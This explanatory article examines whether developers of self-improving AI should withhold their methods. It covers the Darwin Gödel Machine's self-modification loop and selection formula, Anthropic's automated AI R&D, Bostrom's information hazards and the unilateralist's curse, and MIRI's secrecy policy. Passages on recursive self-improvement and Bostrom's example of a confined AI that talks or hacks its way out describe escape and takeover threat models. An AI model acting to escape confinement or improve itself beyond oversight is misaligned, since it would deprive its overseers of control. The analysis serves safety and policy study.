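# Secrecy in research on self-improving AI: why some developers withhold their methods, and the case against it

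## What self-improvement research is and what can be withheld

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then helps build an even better one. For decades the idea had no working examples, so nobody had to decide whether to publish a method for it (the algorithm, training procedure or system design that produces the improvement). Working examples now exist, but their power is limited. Some researchers think a strong method would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and they keep such work private. Others argue that secrecy slows safety research and shields powerful companies from scrutiny, and that the methods become known anyway. Much of the dispute depends on what a developer keeps private, which depends on what the research consists of.

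### From Good's argument to seed AI

The argument was made in the mid-1960s by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

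Most writers now use "intelligence explosion" to mean recursive self-improvement that sustains itself and speeds up, so that capability grows very fast. I. J. Good inferred that an explosion would follow directly from the ability to design better machines, but whether it would is now an empirical question that calls for measurement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument more like an engineering plan. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits him with coining the term "seed AI". In a November 1999 mailing-list message, he defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself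 again, until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the origin of the phrase "recursive self-improvement" unclear but think it plausible that Yudkowsky coined it too.

At this stage the aim was to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky assumed this was the route to smarter-than-human intelligence, and *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which anyone could download, described the technologies needed to get there. Safety was part of the design from early on, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described features meant to make such a system benevolent. In a message of February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that general intelligence would take 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI, self-improvement 10 percent and friendliness 10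 percent. The institute's emphasis later changed, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues) gave its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The closest thing today to a seed AI is a software agent that edits its own program. An agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that lets the model run commands, change files and work through a task in many steps. The code contains the agent's tools, standing instructions and workflow, and is the part that current systems rewrite.

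Their theoretical ancestor is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected performance. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one before capable language-model agents arrived. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, dropped the proof requirement because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that a change to an AI system will help. Their system instead makes the change and then tests the changed agent on programming tasks. The loop runs as follows.

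1. The run begins with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. The program scores this agent on a benchmark and places it in an archive.
2. The program draws a parent agent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. A separate language model (OpenAI's o1) reads the parent's code together with the log of a task the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up in the style of a software ticket.
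4. The parent carries out the ticket on its own codebase, which yields a new child agent.
5. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it can still edit code, a larger set. Every child that runs and retains the ability to edit a codebase goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The loop then returns to the second step.

The odds in the second step come from a simple formula. An agent with benchmark score $\alpha$ and $n$ working children has weight

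$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solves a fifth of them gets about 0.05, so the program picks it a tenth as often, but it never drops out of the running. Once the better agent has nine working children its weight has also fallen to 0.05, and the search spreads to less explored branches. This had a visible effect. The line of descent that led to the best agent on one benchmark passed through two children that scored below their parents, and a procedure that kept only improvements would have thrown both away.

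That benchmark was SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of the tasks the team tried it on, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gains came from mundane changes: viewing files by line ranges instead of whole, editing by replacing a specific piece of text, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose among them.

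Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and its gains tapered off early. This result is more telling for recursive self-improvement, because it is evidence that agents that had become better at coding had also become better at improving agents. The comparison is not quite even, since the full system cost about twice as much to run. Leakage is also a possible problem, because the model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's private tests. The researchers read the logs and modifications and found no sign of memorised answers. Part of the gain also carried over to tests the agents had never seen. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot (up from 14.2), and the one that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench (up from 20.0).

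A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated 22,000 dollars, mostly in fees for using commercial models. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost 350 dollars on SWE-bench and about 5 dollars on Polyglot with a smaller model.

The team ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that kept it from altering the host machine, with time limits and restricted network access. They confined modifications to the agent's own Python code, monitored the changes, and used the archive to record which agent had made each edit. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. They then released the code publicly, and planned to leave out any component that grants elevated system access and to make sandboxing the default.

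The Darwin Gödel Machine is far from Yudkowsky's seed AI. The language models inside its agents stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues mention, as future work, agents that rewrite their own training scripts and so update the underlying model. Other systems loosen some of these limits. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the earlier Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents can also modify the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. Academics publish most of this research, and they now hold a workshop on recursive self-improvement.

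### Automation inside the companies

The larger effort is inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is called AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers. A company's models write code and run experiments for the next generation of models rather than rewriting themselves, and people supervise them to varying degrees.

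In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind this figure, which comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic measured Claude's share of the work from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, so the results are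 self-reported. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company did commit to publishing the numbers regularly, to narrow the gap between what frontier developers know about their development process and what the public knows.

Recursive self-improvement has begun under the broader definition given at the start, but not under Anthropic's, which reserves the term for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously. Whether the self-improvement loop can keep itself going matters more than the definition, and Cunningham, an economist at the evaluation nonprofit METR, has studied this question with his co-authors.

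Their model tracks two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, is high when a developer needs little computing power to train a model to a given level. Capability, $C$, is what the resulting models can do. The model then asks how the rate of new algorithmic improvements, written $\dot{A}$, responds as $A$ rises. It measures the responses as elasticities, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates by its own force, with no added staff or computing power, when

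$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term captures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below one, because ideas get harder to find. The second term captures the loop Good had in mind, in which better algorithms make more capable models and those models find more improvements. This term has to be large enough to bring the sum up to one. If the sum stays below one, AI still speeds up research, but the extra growth fades unless people and computing power keep being added. An intelligence explosion therefore does not follow "unquestionably", as Good claimed, because a machine that can do all the research may still face diminishing returns or be limited by an input it cannot supply.

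Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition for a self-sustaining loop is met if one additional point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities raises AI R&D productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate the actual effect since the launch of coding agents at about 9 percent, so the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026. They call the calculation rough, and it relies on engineers' reports of their own speed-up. Because the effect has been growing, they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Bottlenecks of the kind the model describes have already appeared. Human review of code had become one at Anthropic by mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

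In November METR published a study conducted inside Anthropic. The company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) reports. Staff still used the models mainly as assistants. A doubled pace does not by itself contradict the September estimate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a closely related threshold, argues that fast growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-sustaining loop, because a developer can also move fast by putting more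 resources into the work.

Readers of the METR study cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR acknowledged that the company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly defended the decision, writing that an account of exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The company thus disclosed the result but withheld the method, citing both commercial and safety reasons.

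### Information hazards

McCandlish's second reason concerns what is usually called an information hazard. The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition leaves open how to respond to such a risk. Bostrom set out to catalogue the ways knowledge can cause harm, left policy aside, and remarked that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

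He sorted the hazards partly by the form in which information travels, and four of these forms matter for self-improvement research. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. In AI, this would be working code or a complete training recipe. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such detail. A well-prepared developer may need only the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, and sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to succeed. The idea behind the Darwin Gödel Machine is to test changes instead of proving that they help, and to keep the failures that still run. A competent programmer could build some version of it from that sentence.

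An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of methods to choose from, and a discussion that singles out the effective ones saves him the search. Bostrom notes that trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who discovers the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy without explanation. Bostrom's main illustration is a bad role model, but he introduces the category with the processes and organisational structures that give a firm an edge and that a competitor might imitate. How a company divides research between its staff and 30,000 agents is information of this sort.

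Bostrom also defined an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a risk in which the threat comes primarily from a program's cognitive sophistication rather than from any physical equipment it controls at the outset. His example is a superintelligent system that its makers confine to a text interface and that talks or hacks its way out. The danger comes from the system itself, regardless of who has read about it. (His summary table lists this hazard under "information system hazards", though his text says that it typically is not one.) Publication is linked to this risk through another of his categories, the development hazard, in which progress in a field of knowledge leads to capabilities with bad consequences. On this view, a published self-improvement method would be an idea or data hazard, and the harm to fear would be that somebody uses it to build a system that is dangerous in its own right.

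### What a developer can withhold

Withholding means deliberately not publishing, whether from fear of harm, for commercial advantage or both. A developer can withhold each of six things separately, and the two cases above differ on most of them.

| What a developer can withhold | What it consists of | Darwin Gödel Machine | AI R&D automation at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existence of a result | That the process works, and how well | Published | Published |
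| The idea | The general approach, without the details | Published | Published in outline |
| The method | The algorithm, training procedure or system design that produces the improvement | Published, with pseudocode and prompts | Withheld |
| The code | The software that carries out the method | Released | Training code withheld |
| The weights | The numbers a model acquires in training, which anyone needs in order to run it | None of its own; it used other companies' models | Withheld |
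| Facts about use | What the system does inside the organisation, how much of it runs, at what cost and under what safeguards | Published | Published in part |

Anthropic's column is typical of the leading companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems.

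Publishing some of these items reveals others. Anyone who has the code can work out the method from it, whereas published weights let people run a model without learning how its developer trained it. Rivals can learn from an announced result that the method is worth looking for, even if the developer discloses nothing else. A method can also be more useful to its recipient than it was to its author, because someone else may since have supplied a better model to use with it. Zhang and colleagues published an agent design that had evolved with one Claude model. When they ran it with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, while the design they had started from scored 19.0 percent with the same newer model.

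Facts about how a company uses its AI are the hardest to classify. Outsiders want them mainly to judge risk, especially when the company relies on internal deployment (the use of an AI system inside the company that built it), which few outsiders can observe. Most of these facts, such as the share of work that Claude leads or the number of agents running, would not help a competitor much. But a precise account of which uses of AI speed up research, and by how much, is also a good part of the method. Anthropic cut this material from METR's report.

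## The case for withholding methods

In July 2001 a member of a mailing list asked Yudkowsky why the Singularity Institute had no project on SourceForge, a website where volunteers wrote software together in public, and whether the institute thought open-sourcing its work would be bad. Yudkowsky gave three practical objections and did not mention misuse or loss of control. He said that open source works best when programmers already understand what they are building (Linux was not the first version of Unix). He also said that an open-source project is hard to start without running code that does something impressive, and a general intelligence might need a great deal of code before it did anything at all. Finally, he said that open source suits loosely coordinated volunteers, while the early stages of an AI would probably need a very close team. He had once planned to open-source the AI itself,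 and he still expected to release at least one of the tools.

A separate argument for withholding methods is that publishing them is dangerous. It has three premises: a self-improvement method makes its recipient better able to improve it further, publication cannot be undone, and making such a system safe takes longer than making it work. If all three hold, the first person to make full use of a published method may not be careful. Yudkowsky gave much of the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophic risks.

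### The premises

Most dangerous knowledge gives its recipient a fixed amount of power. A government with the design of a hydrogen bomb can build that bomb, but the bomb doesn't help it design a better one. A self-improvement method could give its recipient increasing power, because the AI it produces can work on improving the method. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compares an intelligence explosion to a pen balanced on its tip. Once the pen leans a little, gravity pulls it further, and smarter systems would likewise find it easier to make themselves smarter.

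He also uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to show how much can depend on a small difference. A chain reaction dies out if the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another is below one, and grows if it is above one. The physicists built the reactor one layer at a time, and at the 57th layer it could sustain a reaction. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to an AI whose improvements lead to further improvements. If each one triggers 0.9994 more on average, a single improvement starts a chain of about 1,700 before stopping. If each one triggers 1.0006, the chain can grow without limit, though somebody who studied one improvement at a time would see almost no difference between the two systems.

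Developers may be poorly placed to judge how dangerous their method is, because they see what it does with their own models and ideas, and a reader may have better ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a mild example, since its published design scored higher with a newer model. But Cunningham and colleagues estimated that even the much larger self-improvement loop at frontier developers was not yet self-sustaining. Published methods do add to what their readers can do, but so far the addition has been modest.

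A group can publish a withheld method later, but it cannot take back a published one once others have copies. A group that is unsure how dangerous its method is therefore has a reason to wait, because it may learn more in the meantime. However, safety researchers elsewhere cannot use the method while it stays private, and if somebody else publishes it first, the group can no longer choose whether to keep it secret.

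Several arguments support the claim that safety takes longer, which is the most contested of the three. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argues that engineers can't wait until they need safety to invent it, then add it to a finished design. A system that rewrites itself many times has to keep the same goals through every rewrite, and he thought the leading techniques of the time were unsuited to this. Neural networks were opaque, and programs produced by simulated evolution did what their makers asked most of the time but might also do something else. Most relevant to publication is what he calls the nightmare scenario, in which the field has mature, powerful and publicly available techniques that combine into an unsafe AI, while building a safe one would require redoing three decades of work. People who hope to make progress on the problem, he writes, have to start training full-time years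 before anyone urgently needs them.

Another argument comes from Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director when he wrote its 2018 strategy update. He argues that developers can reach a powerful system by trial and error, without understanding what they are doing. Evolution produced human intelligence this way, with no model of what it was building, but human brains pursue video games, ice cream and birth control even where these work directly against the spread of their genes. If aiming a system at a chosen goal requires understanding and building one does not, developers who skip the understanding will tend to finish first.

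A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *the magnitude of his own folly* describes safe AI as general AI with many possible designs ruled out as unstable. Someone who will accept any working design therefore has more designs to find than someone who will accept only stable ones.

Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, reportedly described the resulting race by saying that the Singularity Institute had to discover differential equations before anyone unconcerned with safety discovered algebra. The remark survives only second-hand, in an online discussion of whether AI researchers should publish. Algebra stands for the knowledge that makes a powerful AI possible, and differential equations for the further knowledge that makes it safe. A participant objected that the task was absurd, because nobody can discover differential equations without first discovering algebra. That order is unavoidable, and it is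 why publication matters, because the careful group will know how to build a powerful AI for some time before it knows how to make one safe. If the group needs three more years of safety work after its method first runs, but publishes the method on the day it runs, every reader willing to skip that work gets a three-year head start.

### Insights with unknown uses

The arguments so far concern methods that their holders recognise as powerful. In its 2018 update, MIRI extended the case to research whose uses nobody can yet see, and announced that most of its results would stay internal by default. MIRI was trying to work out what words like "optimization" and "alignment" mean precisely enough to build on, which is far removed from writing code that rewrites itself. Soares calls this work "deconfusion" and describes it as making it possible to think about a topic without constantly talking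 nonsense by accident. For example, a child who is confused about infinity might ask what happens if you subtract it from both sides of an equation. Mathematicians eventually developed concepts that let an ordinary student avoid this confusion.

Soares sees two ways in which success at this could turn out, and he gives a mathematical analogy for each.

Interval arithmetic is the harmless example. An ordinary computer calculation of a square root takes one number and returns one number, with a small rounding error of unknown size. Interval arithmetic takes lower and upper bounds on the input and returns lower and upper bounds on the result. For an input between 1.99 and 2.01, it returns bounds of 1.410 and 1.418. Working out how to do this takes careful thought about errors, and the result is useful to anyone who needs a guarantee, but it doesn't make computers faster. Soares says that if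 alignment research yields insights of this sort, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can so that AI developers adopt them.

The other analogy is probability theory. Probability and statistics were central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still shape how researchers think about it. This is true even though probability theory alone is not enough to recognize a picture of a cat, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. A theory of how to aim an optimizer at a goal might likewise help researchers find better optimizers. Soares thinks it is much less clear that MIRI should spread such insights.

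Nobody can tell at the outset which sort an insight is, and the answer may depend on ideas that follow five or ten years later. Soares concludes that this calls for conservatism about releases and "potentially very long delays". He accepts that sharing MIRI's ideas would be less dangerous if current deep learning was already on the brink of human-level AI, because they would have little time to influence capabilities. But he was unwilling to rely on that, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left.

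Another argument for secrecy is that it helps researchers think freely, whether or not any particular fear is justified. MIRI's researchers reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not had time to examine, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats where everyone knew nothing said would be shared. Privacy let them have an idea first and assess it afterwards. This evidence is self-reported, including by Soares, so it shows that the researchers felt freer but not whether they made more discoveries. Soares also says that he is explaining what he believes, not offering an argument that should persuade any rational person in his position.

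The reasoning has weak points. Probability theory dates from the seventeenth century and deep neural networks from the late twentieth. No delay that a research institute could impose would have revealed the connection, so the example shows that foresight is hard, but not that waiting helps. An insight with unforeseeable uses might also someday help safety as well as capabilities. Soares partly answers this by saying that MIRI's unfinished work was of little use to outsiders anyway. He compares it to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. But work that outsiders cannot use for safety would also be hard for them to use for capabilities. The argument for withholding is strongest once the work is finished and clear, but Soares agrees that the findings must eventually be published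 if they are to affect how anyone builds AI.

Logical induction, MIRI's way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, gives a slight indication of how the worry works out in practice. Before releasing it, MIRI checked "paranoidly" that it was not dangerous, according to Salamon, whom Soares quotes. Soares reported in 2018 that practising machine learning researchers were not using it at all.

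### The unilateralist's curse

MIRI can control only what it publishes itself. If several groups have the same method, it stays private only if all of them keep quiet. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this leads to too much publication even when every group means well. In its opening example, scientists accidentally create a strain of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

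Bostrom and his co-authors give the real case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist. In 1939 Rotblat noticed that the fission of uranium released more neutrons than it took to trigger it, and realised that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed that others were finding the same thing, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. Bostrom and his co-authors say this triggered the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat, but they think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

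The unilateralist's curse resembles a problem with auctions. If many bidders estimate the value of an oil field and their average estimate is about right, the winning bidder has probably overestimated it. Similarly, the group that publishes a hazardous method tends to be the one that most underestimates the harm.

In the mathematical model there are $N$ agents, and the true value of the action to everyone is $V^*$, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent sees $V^*$ plus a random error of its own and acts if the sum is positive. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is no larger than $x$, then each agent wrongly approves a harmful action with probability $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$, and the probability that at least one of them does so is

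$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent mistakenly acts about 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the probability that at least one acts is about 50 percent. As long as large enough errors are possible, this probability approaches 100 percent as the number of agents grows.

Suppose that 20 groups hold a hazardous self-improvement method, and that each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they judge independently, the chance that all 20 keep it private is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent, which leaves a 64 percent chance that at least one publishes it. To bring the overall risk down to 5 percent, every group would have to cut its error rate to about a quarter of one percent.

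Real groups do not judge independently, because they read the same papers, hire from the same universities and talk to each other. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that agents are likely to have overlapping information and that allowing for this makes the model far more complex. In a simple case that shows the direction of the effect, all the groups rely on one shared analysis half the time and reach the same verdict, and they judge separately the rest of the time. Each group still errs 5 percent of the time.

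| Groups holding the method | Errors independent | Errors shared half the time | Errors always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 49% | 5% |

Correlation therefore weakens the curse, and perfect correlation removes it. But the 5 percent figure may still be too low if all the groups share a reason for optimism.

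Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity," under which someone in this position should become less likely to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways of doing so.

Developers can pool their data and reasoning before any of them decides whether to publish, but this works badly for hazardous methods because they may disagree about whether to share that information at all.

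Groups can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. Before publishing, a group asks how dangerous the method is likely to be, given that every other holder has considered publishing it and declined. In the paper's example, where true values and errors have the same spread, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero, one of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and one of four only on an estimate above 1 standard deviation.

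The last way is for a group to keep its own opinion but defer to others in deciding whether to publish. It might follow existing rules, accept a majority vote among those able to publish, or, if a vote is impossible, publish only if it believes a majority would approve. This has precedents in biology. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference settled guidelines in February 1975. Some scientific journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous content after two studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons.

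If each of 20 independent groups has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving publication, the chance that a majority will do so is below one in a billion. If the groups always make the same errors, the chance remains 5 percent. Voting corrects the mistakes of outliers, which are what the curse consists of, but not mistakes the groups share. The 2013 version also points out that outsiders cannot judge whether knowledge is dangerous unless they have it, and that giving it to them already discloses it. A vote restricted to groups that have the knowledge is biased toward publication, since groups that thought the research too dangerous may have stopped before they had anything to publish.

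Bostrom and his co-authors raise the main doubt about the principle themselves. They write that it is not at all clear that the world would be better off if people had always followed it, because mavericks acting against the opinion of their contemporaries brought about much of what people now call progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the people cleared to read them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply published online, makes this concession central to its case. The 2013 version of Bostrom's paper adds that the principle may help already powerful groups act together, such as mafia bosses whose cartel survives because none of them defects.

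They answer that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference, but that science now has little of that excess because it rewards originality. This seems right about universities, where researchers have strong reasons to publish new methods. It fits frontier developers less well, because they already have a commercial reason to keep methods private and the model assumes agents who care only about the common good. The curse is a better argument for caution among academics, independent researchers and potential leakers than for more secrecy at companies that are already secretive.

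### What the argument depends on

Withholding a single method prevents much harm only if that method makes a large difference. The evidence from published systems suggests that individual methods make small differences, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains came from conveniences such as better file editing. The acceleration inside Anthropic is larger, but it depends on the company's models and compute as well as on how the company uses them. When progress consists of many small improvements, keeping one private changes little. A developer would have to withhold most of them, which requires secrecy across a whole research programme and has correspondingly greater drawbacks.

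The benefit of withholding a method also depends on how soon others find it. Soares lists this among the considerations against delay, since the longer MIRI waits to release a finding, the more likely it is that somebody else discovers it independently. If that takes six months, withholding gives the careful group six months, and the benefit depends on what the group can do in that time. Rediscovery also makes the curse worse, because each new discoverer is another group that might publish. If the number of groups with the method rises from 5 to 20, the risk of publication in the independent case rises from 23 percent to 64 percent.

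The remaining condition is that takeoff (the passage from human-level to far greater capability) is fast. Yudkowsky writes in his 2008 chapter that if one reckless project cannot cause a global catastrophe, it may be enough for most AI researchers to be careful. They would learn from each other's successes, and a law could require them to report their safety strategies publicly. That is closer to an argument for openness. But if takeoff is fast, the outcome depends mainly on the first system to cross some threshold, and a careful majority offers no protection if a reckless project gets there first. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were more likely than not, but admitted that he could not calculate the probability.

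Nobody has observed such a jump. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future, but even that need not be very fast. Some defenders of withholding reply that a fast takeoff does not have to be likely to justify secrecy. In the discussion where Salamon's image appears, one participant argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance would be too high to allow public discussion of how to build an AI, because the whole future is at stake and a delay of some years matters very little by comparison. This assumes that secrecy itself carries no catastrophic risk. If withholding methods has even a small chance of slowing the safety work that would have prevented a disaster, secrecy also puts the whole future at risk, and the choice depends on which of the two small probabilities is larger.

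## Secrecy policies and agreements among researchers

Researchers who see a case for withholding results still have to decide which ones to keep private, who else may see them and who can change the decision. Their arrangements range from conversations with colleagues to employment contracts. Most of the looser arrangements come from people who fear that publishing could cause harm. Companies' rules also protect their products, so their reasons for withholding results are harder to tell.

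### Informal practice

In an online discussion in early 2013, a Singularity Institute staff member said the institute had to decide case by case whether to keep research secret. Someone had asked why it kept any research secret when outsiders might want to use its safety mechanisms or help with them. The staff member mentioned a meeting the following week, with Yudkowsky and a few others, about whether to publish a particular piece of progress. The institute planned to discuss the many low-risk questions openly. The staff member did not expect secrecy to put the institute ahead, since its design would probably not lead the field anyway. The staff member added that the institute could also try to build relationships with leading AI researchers and share safety work with them, though Yudkowsky might disagree about spreading safety ideas to other projects.

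A meeting like this is a small version of what Bostrom and his co-authors recommend, but colleagues at a small institute have read the same arguments and are likely to make the same mistakes.

People also keep information private for each other's sake. Some in this community use "exfohazard" for information that is harmful if it spreads, as opposed to information that harms the person who learns it. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes a norm that people not pass on information that others consider dangerous, even if they think it harmless themselves. Under this norm, the most worried person can veto sharing. An exception for facts that the listener later discovers independently would also be a problem, because hearing the secret can steer him toward the research that leads to it, and he may then sincerely believe that he found it alone.

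The participant who would not tolerate even a one-in-a-thousand risk recommended the strictest informal practice, which is never to discuss the subject in public. Nobody knows how many people do this, because there is no record of those who do.

Any norm of secrecy had little influence on the wider field by 2026. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that year, the magazine Foom reported that scientists were pursuing recursive self-improvement publicly and that the leaders of AI companies discussed it openly. A group of academic and corporate researchers had organised what Foom describes as the first formal workshop explicitly on the subject, for April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main AI conferences. Their proposal predicted more than 500 attendees. The proposal and the workshop's website said little about safety.

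David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Foom that the research was "unconscionable" and that the field was treating it like an arcane mathematical problem. Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, agreed that the organisers could have made the emphasis on safety clearer. He added that they considered self-improvement to be at an early stage, wanted to encourage a broad range of methods, and would welcome safety research. An open workshop carries little risk if current methods are weak, and the modest gains of published systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine support Zhuge's view that the work is at an early stage. Krueger's objection has more force if researchers keep publishing everything once the methods are no longer weak.

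### MIRI's nondisclosed-by-default rule

In its November 2018 strategy update, MIRI announced a formal rule that made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares wrote that most of its results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually base such a decision on a specific safety benefit it expected from the release. In most of computer science, by contrast, researchers publish their results unless they have a reason to withhold them.

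MIRI's secrecy policy covered the study of concepts such as "optimization", but also some work that was closer to developing a method. Soares, Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had started several new lines of research, partly to find an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments that reduce their errors. MIRI wanted something as widely applicable as gradient descent but easier to understand and to direct toward a chosen goal. It was not trying to make the alternative faster or cheaper, and Soares guessed that most outsiders would find the work of no practical interest. He ruled out sharing the technical details any time soon.

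Soares gave several reasons for the rule besides the fear that insights might have unforeseen uses, and the first was speed. MIRI wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe quickly, and its researchers could have new ideas sooner if they did not spend time explaining old ones or defending them to a wide audience. He compared this to start-ups that work in "stealth mode" because it helps them focus. The rule could therefore make sense even to someone who thought MIRI's results were harmless.

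The rule also gave the whole institute some of the freedom that researchers had reported in closed rooms. Ideas could leave those rooms only after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process", if at all, and only if everyone present actively supported it. Soares thought it helped to put off checking whether an idea was dangerous, even when the worry turned out to be silly.

He described release as an explicit decision but did not say who would make it. MIRI could release its research to the general public, or only to other closed safety groups or groups strongly committed to security and the common good.

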